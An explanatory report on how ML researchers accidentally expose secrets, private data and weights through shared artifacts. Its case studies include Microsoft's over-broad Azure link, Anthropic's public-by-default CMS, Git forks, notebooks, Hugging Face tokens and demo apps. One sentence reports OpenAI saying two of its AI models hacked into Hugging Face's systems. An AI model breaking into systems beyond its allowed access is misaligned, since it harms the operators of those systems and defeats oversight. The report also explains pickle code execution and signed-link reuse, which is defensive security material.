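# Accidental exposure of secrets, private data and model weights through shared machine-learning artifacts

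## What researchers share and what can escape with it

Researchers at Microsoft posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that anyone could download their free image-recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The security company Wiz found the exposure in June 2023 and reported it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

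Besides papers, machine-learning researchers publish training data, trained models, code and small programs that let visitors try the result. They do so partly because their colleagues expect to check the work and build on it. An *artifact* is any file or bundle that researchers publish with their work. Accidental exposure happens when an artifact contains, or gives access to, something its publisher did not mean to release, such as a password, a colleague's messages or a model still in development. The public can then reach this material without breaking in.

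### What researchers publish, and where

Most research code sits in a Git repository. Git records every saved change to a folder, so anyone who downloads a public repository normally gets the earlier versions too. A deleted file stays in those versions unless its author rewrites the history. For this reason Britain's Home Office, in *SEGAS-00006 Managing secrets*, forbids its developers to put passwords and keys into a system like Git. GitHub is the best-known host for code. The company Hugging Face runs the largest *model hub*, a website that hosts models, datasets and demo apps for download. It keeps all of them in Git repositories.

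Researchers often write exploratory code in notebooks, which are documents that combine blocks of code, notes and the output the code printed when it last ran. Saving a notebook also saves that output. If a researcher prints a configuration setting to check it, and the setting contains a password, the password can stay in the file even after she deletes the line that printed it.

A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Some contain a few hundred hand-labelled sentences, while others are copies of large parts of the public web that nobody has read in full. Researchers also make new datasets, called *derivative datasets*, by copying, filtering or mixing old ones. These keep whatever was in the originals, except what the filter happened to remove.

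Training produces *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers save them in files called *checkpoints*, both during training and at the end, so checkpoints not meant for release can be stored beside the one the team plans to publish. A released model comes with a *model card*, a document that describes its training, tests and limits. Hugging Face can add charts of the training run to a model's page if the uploader leaves the training logs in the repository.

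Demo apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, are small hosted programs that let a visitor try a model in a browser. Many of them depend on an outside service, such as a paid language model, and the developer has to store the key for that service. In its *Spaces Overview*, Hugging Face tells developers to enter keys on the app's settings page, where the running program can read them, and to keep them out of the code. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a duplicate of a public Space includes the full Git history, but the new owner has to enter the secrets again by hand. Anyone who duplicates a Space therefore gets any keys in its code, but not those in its settings.

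Researchers put files that are too large for Git, or that change too often, in a storage bucket, a container for files at a cloud provider. Hugging Face now offers its own buckets and suggests them for training checkpoints, logs and intermediate files, much of which a team would not normally publish. A public page can link to files in a private bucket, usually through a *signed link*, a web address containing a signature that grants access without a login. Microsoft's researchers shared their models through a signed link.

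Papers carry hidden material too. arXiv, the main server for papers that have not yet gone through a journal, asks authors for the LaTeX source, the text file of typesetting commands from which software produces the PDF. Readers can download that source. arXiv's operators explain in *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?* that they want it because they can convert it into web pages that visually impaired readers find easier to use, and into future formats. But the source may also contain comments, which are notes that authors write to themselves or each other and that do not appear in the PDF. The operators leave it to authors to remove these before submitting. They provide a one-line command for doing so and mention a third-party cleaning tool, which they do not support.

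### The size and ownership of Hugging Face

Much of this material is now on one website, Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025.

Hugging Face's documentation gives the number of datasets as 1.5 million in one paragraph and "over 500k" in another. The firmest count is in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, where Dylan Ayrey reports that his company, Truffle Security, copied every public dataset on the hub, roughly 815,000 repositories, of which about 670,000 went through the scan cleanly.

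As of early December 2026, Hugging Face is still a separate company, though several news reports describe it as already owned by Nvidia. Nvidia agreed on 3 September to buy it for about $12.9 billion, but regulators have not yet cleared the purchase. Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December, the companies still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's hardware.

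### Secrets, and what limits them

A *secret* is a string that grants access, such as a password, an access token, a private cryptographic key, or an API key (the code a program sends when it calls an online service). Often the provider checks only the string, so anyone who copies it can do what its owner could do with it.

How much a leaked secret exposes depends on its *scope*, meaning what it lets its holder do and to which files or accounts. For example, the creator of a signed link in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, chooses all of its limits. The link can open one file or an entire storage account, and it can allow only reading or also writing and deleting. The creator can also restrict it to certain network addresses and set it to expire in minutes or decades. Microsoft (2023) recommends the smallest scope that will do the job and a lifetime of an hour or less. But readers expect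 the download link in a research repository to work for years, which gives researchers a reason to choose a distant expiry date.

Narrow scope seems to help in practice. In *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers*, the University of Illinois advises its programmers to issue more secrets with fewer privileges each, and says this has limited the damage from security incidents on its campus.

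Searches of public files for secrets also turn up many strings that look like keys but don't work, because they have expired or were made up for a tutorial. A *live* secret is one that its provider still accepted when somebody tested it. Ayrey's team ran this test on the keys it counted. It then looked at nothing beyond metadata, such as the size of a database.

A "live" secret may give little access. Of the 3,343 Amazon cloud keys that passed the team's identity check, only 907 could list the account's storage buckets. Working logins to MongoDB, a common type of database, mostly led to very little data. The median database cluster held 2.8 megabytes, and many of the names suggested tutorials and side projects, but the largest cluster held 617.7 gigabytes. The number of live secrets is therefore a poor guide to the harm they could do, and most of that harm may come from a few of them.

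*Revocation* means making a secret stop working at its provider. *Rotation* means revoking it and issuing a new one. Either can be difficult. Azure keeps no record of individual links of the type that Microsoft's researchers used, so the owner can cancel one only by changing the account key that signed it, which also cancels every other link signed with that key. Microsoft also offers links that depend on a stored policy, which the owner can withdraw separately, but someone has to set this up beforehand.

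### Three kinds of exposed material

Exposed material can be a secret, private data, or a model's weights and plans for unreleased models. The owner's options afterwards depend on which of these leaked.

The owner of a leaked secret, such as an access key, can remedy the leak by having the provider revoke the key. This makes every copy useless, including copies the owner never learns about. Deleting the file that contained the key is much less effective because copies elsewhere still work.

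Private data includes messages, computer backups, customer records and the personal details of people who appear in a dataset. The owner cannot revoke this data once it is exposed, but can close the source, ask other websites to take down their copies and warn the people concerned. Microsoft disabled its researchers' link two days after Wiz reported it, which prevented further downloads but could not affect any copies strangers had already made.

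Weights are similar, but whoever holds them can also run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) suggests how little a takedown achieves. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an *open-weight model* (one whose developer lets anyone download the weights), that its uploader had altered and advertised for cyberattacks. Another altered version by the same uploader remained on the site. This is only indirect evidence about accidents, because the developer had released the original weights on purpose and Hugging Face may have chosen to leave the second version up. Still, a developer whose weights leaked by accident would have no better means of getting them back from the people who had downloaded them.

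Leaked plans are a less serious problem. A document shared by accident may reveal the name, abilities or launch date of an unreleased model, and the leak cannot be undone, but the information becomes much less sensitive once the developer announces the model.

One kind of exposure often leads to another. The computer backups in Microsoft's storage contained passwords and private keys, while a single secret in Ayrey's scan gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, covering by his estimate about 3.7% of the world's population. Revoking a secret prevents further use but can't undo access that has already happened. The harm therefore depends on the *exposure window*, the time from a secret's publication to its revocation, and on whether anyone used the secret during that time.

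### What counts as an accident

In this report, an exposure is accidental when people who were entitled to publish something published more than they intended. Three other kinds of event can give the same people access to the same files.

In a deliberate leak, someone with legitimate access passes the material on, knowing that the owner would object. For example, an outside researcher might receive weights under a *gated release*, in which the publisher approves each applicant, and then post them publicly. In a break-in, an outsider gets past a security control. OpenAI said in July 2026 that two of its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face's data-processing systems, the German broadcaster DW reported. Sometimes a developer publishes a model on purpose and later withdraws it. Copies can remain in circulation, as they can after an accident, but the developer intended to release those files.

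Distinguishing accidental exposure from deliberate leaks and break-ins is mainly useful for prevention. Checking files before release can catch a forgotten password, but it won't stop an employee who has decided to leak. The categories do overlap, however. Ayrey notes that stolen API keys played a part in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and an intruder may well use a key that someone else published by accident.

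It can also be hard to say whose accident it was. Most of the live keys that Ayrey found in datasets belonged to people the datasets' publishers had never heard of. Somebody had left a key on a web page or in a code repository, and a program that gathers text in bulk had picked it up. The publisher then intentionally released the whole dataset.

### From mistake to harm

In most of these cases, private material gets into an artifact, and the artifact becomes public, sometimes months later when a colleague changes a setting. Someone finds the private material, and copies spread. The owner then tries to revoke what can be revoked, but doesn't always succeed.

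Someone pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation ended up in WildChat, a public dataset of chat logs. Other people copied and remixed WildChat, which they could do without knowing that the key was there. By the time Ayrey's team scanned the hub, the key appeared in 10,162 places across 1,131 public datasets, and it still worked.

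To catch leaks early, Hugging Face runs a *secret scanner*, a program that searches files for strings that look like secrets, on everything users upload to public repositories. It emails the uploader when the scanner finds a secret that works. Ayrey attributes the number of live keys largely to warnings that nobody acted on. For a key like the Infura one, the warning goes to the person who uploaded the dataset, but only the key's owner or provider can revoke it.

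## Storage links and settings that open more than the released files

Microsoft's researchers published their link in a GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer, which held the code and models for a study of image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input. In the study, these classifiers were less accurate than ordinary ones but often made better starting points for new tasks, so other researchers had good reason to download them. The repository included instructions to download the files from an Azure address.

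### The Microsoft exposure

The link exposed the 38 terabytes of private files because it opened the whole storage account that held the models. Wiz found that the two employees' backups contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams chat messages from 359 employees. The link also gave its users full control of the files, though they only needed to read them, so anyone who had it could have deleted or replaced files. Yet an administrator who inspected the account would have thought it completely private, because outsiders could get in only with the link.

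The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021 somebody extended it to 6 October 2051, perhaps because the downloads had stopped working. Wiz found the link and reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. The team put a new link on GitHub on 7 July, and Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August. Both companies published their accounts on 18 September. Wiz's timeline does not record whether the 2020 link was as broad as the 2021 one, so the exposure lasted either almost three years or a little more than twenty months.

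Microsoft did not dispute these facts. It added that the two employees had since left the company and that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft and Wiz disagree mainly about the cause. Microsoft said that Azure had no security flaw and that a researcher had accidentally shared a link that gave too much access. Wiz put more blame on the type of link, which it considers unsafe for sharing files outside an organization.

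Microsoft also disclosed that its regular scan of the full history of its public repositories had found the link before Wiz reported it, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. GitHub runs a separate check using rules that Microsoft supplies. At the time, those rules flagged links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft has since widened them to cover any link with excessive permissions or a distant expiry date.

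Wiz's Shir Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have discovered and exploited the exposure. Neither company has said whether anyone else did, and Microsoft may have had trouble finding out. According to Wiz, Azure by default keeps only aggregated activity records, for up to 93 days, and owners have to turn on detailed logs for each storage account and pay for them. Without those logs, no record of a download in 2021 would have remained by June 2023.

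### How Azure signs a link

Azure calls a signed link a *shared access signature* (SAS). Every storage account has account keys, and anyone who holds one can read, change and delete everything in the account. A key holder can use a signed link to grant some of that access without sharing the key.

Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* sets out the steps for the type of link that the researchers used. The creator first chooses the limits. Software on the creator's own computer then writes them out as lines of text in a fixed order: the account's name, the permissions, the storage services and kinds of resource that the link covers, the start and expiry times, and any restrictions on network address and protocol. Finally, it combines this text with the account key:

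signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, text))

HMAC-SHA256 turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Base64 writes this code, the signature, in ordinary characters so that it fits in a web address. The finished link contains the limits in readable form, followed by the signature. For example, "sp=rwlc" allows the link's user to read, write, list and create files. When somebody uses the link, Azure recalculates the signature with its own copy of the key and checks that the two match.

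Visitors can't give themselves more access by editing the link, because any change to the limits requires a different signature. Whoever extended the researchers' link to 2051 must therefore have signed a new one, and could have chosen narrower limits then.

The signature in this type of link does not cover a folder or file name, so a visitor can copy it from the address of a released model, attach it to the address of another file in the same account, and download that file too. The creator cannot confine the link to the released models, but can withhold permission to list files, so that visitors would have to guess the names of any private ones.

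Azure keeps no record of these links because they are signed on the creator's machine. According to Wiz, when a user makes one in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link. An administrator therefore has no list of links and may learn of one only if somebody uses it while detailed logging is on. Replacing the account key to cancel one link also cancels every other link signed with it, so a team with years of such download links in its papers and repositories would have good reason to hesitate.

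### Account, service and user-delegation links

Microsoft's researchers used an *account* link, the broadest type described in Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*. Azure also offers *service* and *user-delegation* links, which give the owner more control.

A service link covers only one storage service, and its creator can narrow it to one container or file. The creator still signs it with the account key, but the link can refer to a *stored access policy*, a set of limits that Azure keeps alongside the container. The link then carries only the policy's name, and Azure looks up the limits each time somebody uses the link. According to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*, the owner can shorten the policy's lifetime, reduce its permissions or delete it, and the change immediately affects every link that refers to the policy. Each container can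 have up to five policies.

The creator of a user-delegation link signs it with a temporary key instead of the account key, and gets that key by logging in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that someone using the link can take an action only if both the link and its creator's own permissions allow it. A researcher who can only read a folder therefore cannot create a link that lets strangers delete it. The link also contains an identifier for its creator and lasts at most seven days.

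| | Account link | Service link | User-delegation link |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can limit | Services, kinds of resource, permissions and dates, but not the folder or file | Container or file, permissions and dates | Container or file and permissions, within the creator's own rights, for up to seven days |
| What the owner can see | No record of its creation; use of the link, if logging is on | No record of its creation; any stored policy; use of the link, if logging is on | Who created it; use of the link, if logging is on |
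| How the owner can revoke it | Replace the account key | Change or delete the stored policy; without one, replace the account key | Revoke the temporary key or remove the creator's permissions, after a possible short delay |

Microsoft recommends user-delegation links as the most secure option, but they expire within a week, so they don't suit a public research release. In *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, a Microsoft employee posting as ellievail (2026) announced a preview of links that work only for one named person, who has to log in. This newer feature could help a team share unreleased files with a collaborator, but it doesn't help with public releases.

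Microsoft's *Create shared access signatures* mentions making the container publicly readable as a simpler option for files that anyone may download. Readers then don't need a signature that might also open the rest of the account. This is safe only if the container has no unreleased files in it. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account. If the researchers had done that, even their account link could have exposed only public data, although strangers could still have altered it.

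Owners can also block long-lived links by changing Azure's defaults. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes how an owner can set a maximum lifetime for links to a storage account. Anyone who creates a link that exceeds this limit gets a warning. By default, the link still works, and Azure records the violation only if the owner has set up logging, but the owner can select a stricter setting that makes Azure reject the link. With that setting and a one-year limit, for example, the 2051 link would not have worked.

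A more drastic option is to make the storage account reject all requests signed with an account key. According to Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy*, this disables all account and service links but leaves user-delegation links working. An organization can also apply this rule to every new storage account its staff create. But storage accounts accept requests signed with account keys by default, so these controls will mostly help organizations that already know about the problem. A research group that keeps the defaults can still publish a link much like the one from 2021.

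### Why permission to overwrite models mattered

The repository's instructions were to download a model file and pass it to a script. The model files were in *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when someone loads a file. A stranger with write access could have added malicious code to the models to attack the people who downloaded them.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. Some instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values from the file. Libraries use these calls to restore models that contain complicated custom objects. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file can call almost any Python function, including os.system, which passes commands to the operating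 system. An attacker's file can use this function to run a command during loading, before the user has tried the model.

A stranger with the Microsoft link could therefore have replaced the models with copies that worked normally but also ran malicious code on each user's computer. Users would have had little reason to suspect the files, since the download instructions were in Microsoft's own repository. Wiz describes this as a possible attack and does not report any tampering. Microsoft's account does not mention a check of the model files.

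Kellas and colleagues cite attackers who used the same method on Hugging Face, with malicious pickle models that stole login details or gave them remote control of the machine. In the same way, a link that exposes one team's files can lead to the theft of secrets from people who have published nothing.

### Model formats that cannot run code

The main alternative to pickle is Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A Safetensors file has a text header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the model's arrays of numbers, then the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions, so loading it cannot run code on the user's machine, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Kellas and colleagues also consider the format secure and cite independent audits. GGUF, a format from August 2023 that people often use to run language models, also restricts files to data. Neither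 format existed when Microsoft's researchers first published their link.

Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and HDF5, two alternatives to pickle for saving models, among the formats that can run code on loading, as pickle can. They say attackers could abuse ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel in particular settings, though they knew of no real attacks.

Data-only formats such as Safetensors protect the user's computer but not the model. Somebody with write access could still replace a Safetensors file with one that contains different weights. Users would be unlikely to notice unless they could compare the file's hash with one the developers had published elsewhere.

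PyTorch, the leading library for building models, gives some protection to people who need to load older pickle files. Its restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, calls only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves users dependent on programs that scan files for suspicious instructions. These scanners raise many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

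Publishers of new models seem to be abandoning pickle. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found it in only 9.3%. Part of the drop is because only the first figure includes older models. Older pickle files can remain in use for years, and publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often keep the pickle version beside it. Some large companies still publish new models in pickle. The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

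Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) described Safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's hub. Safetensors' developers are now working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch can save models in the format. That would help researchers who use pickle only because their software does.

### Storage that is public by default

Microsoft's storage was private until somebody published a link to it. Other systems make every uploaded file public unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used such a system for its website.

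The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, revealed on 26 March 2026 that outsiders could read unpublished Anthropic material through a *content management system*, software in which staff prepare and store web pages and their files. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the files for Fortune, put their number at close to 3,000. The system typically gave each file a public web address on upload. Anyone who sent the right request could also get information about the stored files without a login. A draft could therefore be public even if it had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages.

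Most of the files seemed to be leftovers, such as unused banners and logos. But others included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos.

Nolan (2026) reported the same evening, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that the draft called Mythos the most powerful model Anthropic had ever developed and said it was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. Anthropic planned to give selected organizations early access so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. After Fortune asked about the draft, the company confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. The leak forced Anthropic to discuss the model earlier than planned, but did not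 give anyone the model itself.

Anthropic closed public access after Fortune alerted it. The company blamed "human error" in the configuration of its content management system and said its AI tools were not involved in the error. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. Nothing in Fortune's reports contradicts this, although the retreat plans and the image about parental leave show that the store held more than draft announcements.

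Human error only partly explains the exposure. The security professionals who analyzed it for Fortune pointed to the default setting, which required staff to mark each confidential file as private. If somebody forgets to hide a file that is public by default, the website still looks normal, so these oversights can build up unnoticed, particularly in a store with thousands of files. With a private default, forgetting to publish a file leaves visitors with a missing image or a broken download, and the author is likely to hear about it.

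Anthropic's exposure was in one respect easier to end than Microsoft's. No signed link was in circulation, so Anthropic could close the store without replacing a key that other links and programs relied on. But an open store can be harder for its owner to discover. Microsoft's scanner could recognize a signed link in a public repository, but a public file at an ordinary web address contains no secret to detect. To find such files, an organization has to request them without logging in and compare what comes back with what it meant to publish.

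## Secrets left in code repositories, notebooks and demo apps

Microsoft and Anthropic exposed files in storage that was separate from the artifacts they meant to publish. Researchers also publish secrets inside the artifacts themselves, usually after typing a key into some code to get it working. Some notice later and delete the key from the page visitors see, but people can often still read it elsewhere.

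### Deleted keys in the Git history

A researcher who notices a cloud key in her published script may replace it with a placeholder and save the change, which Git records as a new *commit*. The key no longer appears in the script, but it is still in the earlier commit.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes an autumn 2025 scan of all of GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, that found more than 22,000 live secrets. The company reported them to users and providers, but 80.9% still worked six months later. The most common attempted fix was to overwrite the file, which developers had done in 33% of the repositories with live secrets. In 2.3%, somebody had deleted the repository or made it private, and in 0.9%, somebody had tried to erase the key from the history. Truffle Security found no attempted fix in 63.7%.

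These figures probably overstate how careless developers are. The first scan could only find keys that still worked, so it missed anyone who leaked a key and quickly revoked it. Even so, in more than a third of cases, somebody had apparently noticed the key and chosen a fix that left it working.

Erasing a key from the history takes a special tool that rewrites every commit since the key first appeared. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commits may survive in other people's copies, in pull requests (proposals to merge a change) and in pages that GitHub has cached. An administrator can clear the last two, but the team has to persuade everyone else to clean up their copies. A colleague working from an old copy can put the key back by accident. Rewriting can also draw attention to the key, because anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new history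 and see what the team removed. GitHub therefore advises developers to revoke the key first, and says this may make rewriting unnecessary.

In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov describes searching commits that developers had removed from their histories since 2020. The secrets he found earned $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security problems.

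### Forks, logs and gists

A *fork* is a copy of a GitHub repository that someone makes, usually to change it. GitHub's *Forks* explains that a repository and its forks share their Git data. A commit in one may be accessible from the others, even after its author deletes the fork that contained it. Ayrey said in IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024) that users are likely to think of a fork as completely separate from the original.

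Ayrey's colleague Joe Leon reports in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that he found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company. People had apparently forked a repository to try the company's code, pasted a key into an example file, and deleted the fork when they were done. Most of the keys presumably belonged to these people, so the company would have had little reason to look for them.

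Deleting the original repository doesn't remove a leaked secret if a fork exists. Leon told a major technology company that it had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which had extensive access to the company's code. The company deleted the repository immediately, but Leon could still read the key through a fork whose owner had never copied the commit that contained it.

When a team makes a private repository public, it can also expose code from a private fork. For example, it might develop a tool in the private repository and keep the fork for features it doesn't plan to release. Once the original repository is public, everything committed to the fork up to then is public too, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*. Later commits to the fork stay private. Leon considers this workflow one of the most common ways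 to release software, and a team that follows it could publish unreleased research along with any keys in the fork.

GitHub told Leon that it had designed forks to work this way. The page with the explicit warning covers a version of GitHub's self-hosted software that the company retired in June 2026. The newer *Forks* page warns more generally about shared data, but its entry on making a private repository public says only that the private forks stay private. A reader could easily take this to mean that the forks' contents stay private too.

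Secrets also end up on GitHub outside the repository's files, in *gists* (short pieces of text or code that users share separately) and *workflow logs* (the records of automatic jobs such as tests). If a test prints its settings, the log may contain a key that appears nowhere in the code. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, cite a 2023 case at Travis CI, a company that runs such jobs, in which 4.7 million exposed logs contained more than 73,000 credentials. GitHub's own job service now replaces a secret in the log with a placeholder if the developer has registered it as a secret.

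### Notebooks and configuration files

Notebooks can leak a key through either their code or their saved output. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a month-long search of thousands of public code repositories that found hundreds of working secrets. Notebooks were by far the most leak-prone file type. The keys in them were most often for Hugging Face, followed by Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.

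Some researchers had pasted a key into the code or a comment. Others had printed one, which is easy to do by accident because a notebook displays a variable's value when the user types its name. Some functions for checking a connection also list all its settings, including the key. One developer had followed the usual advice to load the key from outside the code, but then printed the loaded settings, which the notebook saved.

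Researchers often want to publish a notebook's output because it includes the charts and tables that make the notebook useful to readers. Git's ignore list can exclude whole notebook files, but not just their output. Wiz thinks people are also unsure whether to treat a notebook as code, a document or a log. Output that doesn't contain a key may still include error messages that reveal details of the author's computer and network.

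Wiz says its search was not systematic, so we can't use it to estimate how many notebooks contain a key. Nvidia has a better, though older, figure. Its AI Red Team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, that users had run between April 2020 and August 2023. The team found just over 140 different credentials that still worked, for services including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub.

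That is about one live credential for every 25,000 files. The rate per notebook must be higher, because many of the files were successive versions of the same notebook. The team also counted only credentials that its scanner could recognize and test. Kaggle usually supplies the data for its competitions, so entrants may need fewer outside accounts than other researchers and have fewer credentials to expose. Nvidia suggested that code on GitHub might be more secure because more of it is for finished products, but it also found keys when it checked over 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories there.

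Nvidia's explanation for these leaks is that researchers care most about experimenting quickly and don't expect anyone to attack them, since they usually aren't running a product. Running code on Kaggle's computers keeps it away from users' own files, which may make them feel especially safe, but it doesn't protect a key for an outside service, which a stranger can copy and use from anywhere.

Developers also leak keys in configuration files. One common type, *.env*, holds settings that a program reads when it starts. Putting a key there keeps it out of the code, but the developer also has to keep the file out of the repository. A newer type, *mcp.json*, holds settings for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Wiz found that the instructions for many of these connections, including GitHub's official ones, told users to write their keys directly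 into the file. Wiz adds that AI coding assistants tend to write keys into code, and that people who rely on these assistants often don't know how to store keys safely.

### Leaks at leading AI companies

In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* described a more thorough search, covering the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Wiz searched the full history of their GitHub repositories, including forks and deleted forks, and their workflow logs and gists. It also searched the public repositories and gists of people who worked for the companies or contributed to their code.

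Wiz found at least one working secret at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a presence on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. It left out the few companies that had none, so the figure represents roughly thirty companies.

Wiz sells secret scanning and uses the report to advertise its ability to find keys that other scanners miss. The 65% figure also depends heavily on how Wiz counted. A company that exposed one key of little use counts the same as one that exposed a key to all its models, and searching more places and more people's accounts raises the chance of finding at least one key. Wiz's earlier search found exposed secrets at about 20% of the organizations it checked, but the two searches differed too much for the gap to show that AI companies are more careless than others.

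Individual cases show the possible harm more clearly. At one company, which did not let Wiz name it, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found several employees' Weights & Biases keys, which exposed the training data for many private models. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys in scripts, notebooks and .env files. Some gave access to the company's own monitoring system and to a list of its organization's members. The speech-generation company ElevenLabs had left a key in an mcp.json file.

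One company had leaked a secret despite having no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organization. The secret was presumably in somebody's personal repository or gist. This seems to be common. In Wiz's earlier search, 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories, so a company that scans only its own repositories would miss them. Krebs on Security reported a similar case in May 2026, in which a contractor for the US government's cybersecurity agency had kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials for several powerful government cloud accounts.

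The largest company without a detected leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks the company probably manages its secrets well, which is plausible. But one case is weak evidence, and the company may just have been lucky.

LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks quickly, but almost half of Wiz's reports either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. In Wiz's earlier search, most of the founders and staff it contacted at small startups also did not answer.

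### Access tokens for Hugging Face

Researchers use Hugging Face tokens in scripts that download private models or upload new ones. In 2023, Lasso Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems, searched GitHub and Hugging Face and found 1,681 valid tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). These gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

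Of these tokens, 655 could be used to change files, and 77 of those worked on organizations' repositories. An attacker who found them could have altered Meta's Llama 2 and other models with millions of downloads. Lasso's researchers proved they had this access by creating a new model page called "test" in Meta's account. Microsoft's storage link had also let outsiders tamper with models that other people would download. The tokens also gave access to more than 10,000 private models.

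Lasso notified the owners, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among those that revoked their tokens the same day. Lasso had also found that an old type of organization token could still download private models, although Hugging Face had announced the token's retirement. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it.

Hugging Face has since made it easier to limit what a token can do. By mid-2024, it had removed organization tokens and made its default tokens *fine-grained*, so owners could restrict them to particular tasks or repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. But owners can still choose broad permissions, and the change didn't narrow existing tokens. The token that Wiz found in 2025 gave access to about 1,000 private models at one company.

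### Keys built into demo apps

In the largest study of demo apps, Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, the American hosting company Replicate and the Chinese platform ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. About 97% came from Hugging Face. A scanner found 3,418 different tokens written into the files of 4,846 apps.

That is about one app in 200. The most common types were RSA private keys, which are used to prove identity or decrypt messages (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face keys (125). Gu and colleagues do not report how many of the tokens still worked, so the total may include expired keys and made-up examples. It is not directly comparable with the counts of live secrets by Wiz, Nvidia and Lasso.

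Most of the tokens were in source code, where visitors to the apps could read them. Developers often used the same key in several of their apps. Hugging Face was already scanning uploads for secrets, but the researchers found 2,934 different tokens in the code of 3,209 apps there.

Other tokens were in *container images*, packages that hold an app together with the software and files it needs, so that the app runs the same way on any computer. Developers usually start with an existing image and add their own files, so a key in the original ends up in every image built from it. They may never see the key, because it is among thousands of files they didn't write. Gu and colleagues found 357 different tokens in images on Hugging Face and 393 on Replicate.

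Replicate had made this mistake itself. One of its official apps contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps. The official app was a tool for adapting an image generator to a user's own pictures. When somebody trains a model with such a tool, Replicate creates a new app in that person's account and copies the tool's code into it, which probably explains how the token spread.

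The 76 developers had done nothing wrong, and any one of them who deleted the token from their own apps would have left it in the others. Replicate could disable every copy by revoking the token. Gu and colleagues reported the problem to the company, but they don't say in their paper what the token gave access to or whether anyone misused it.

### Keys printed in public logs

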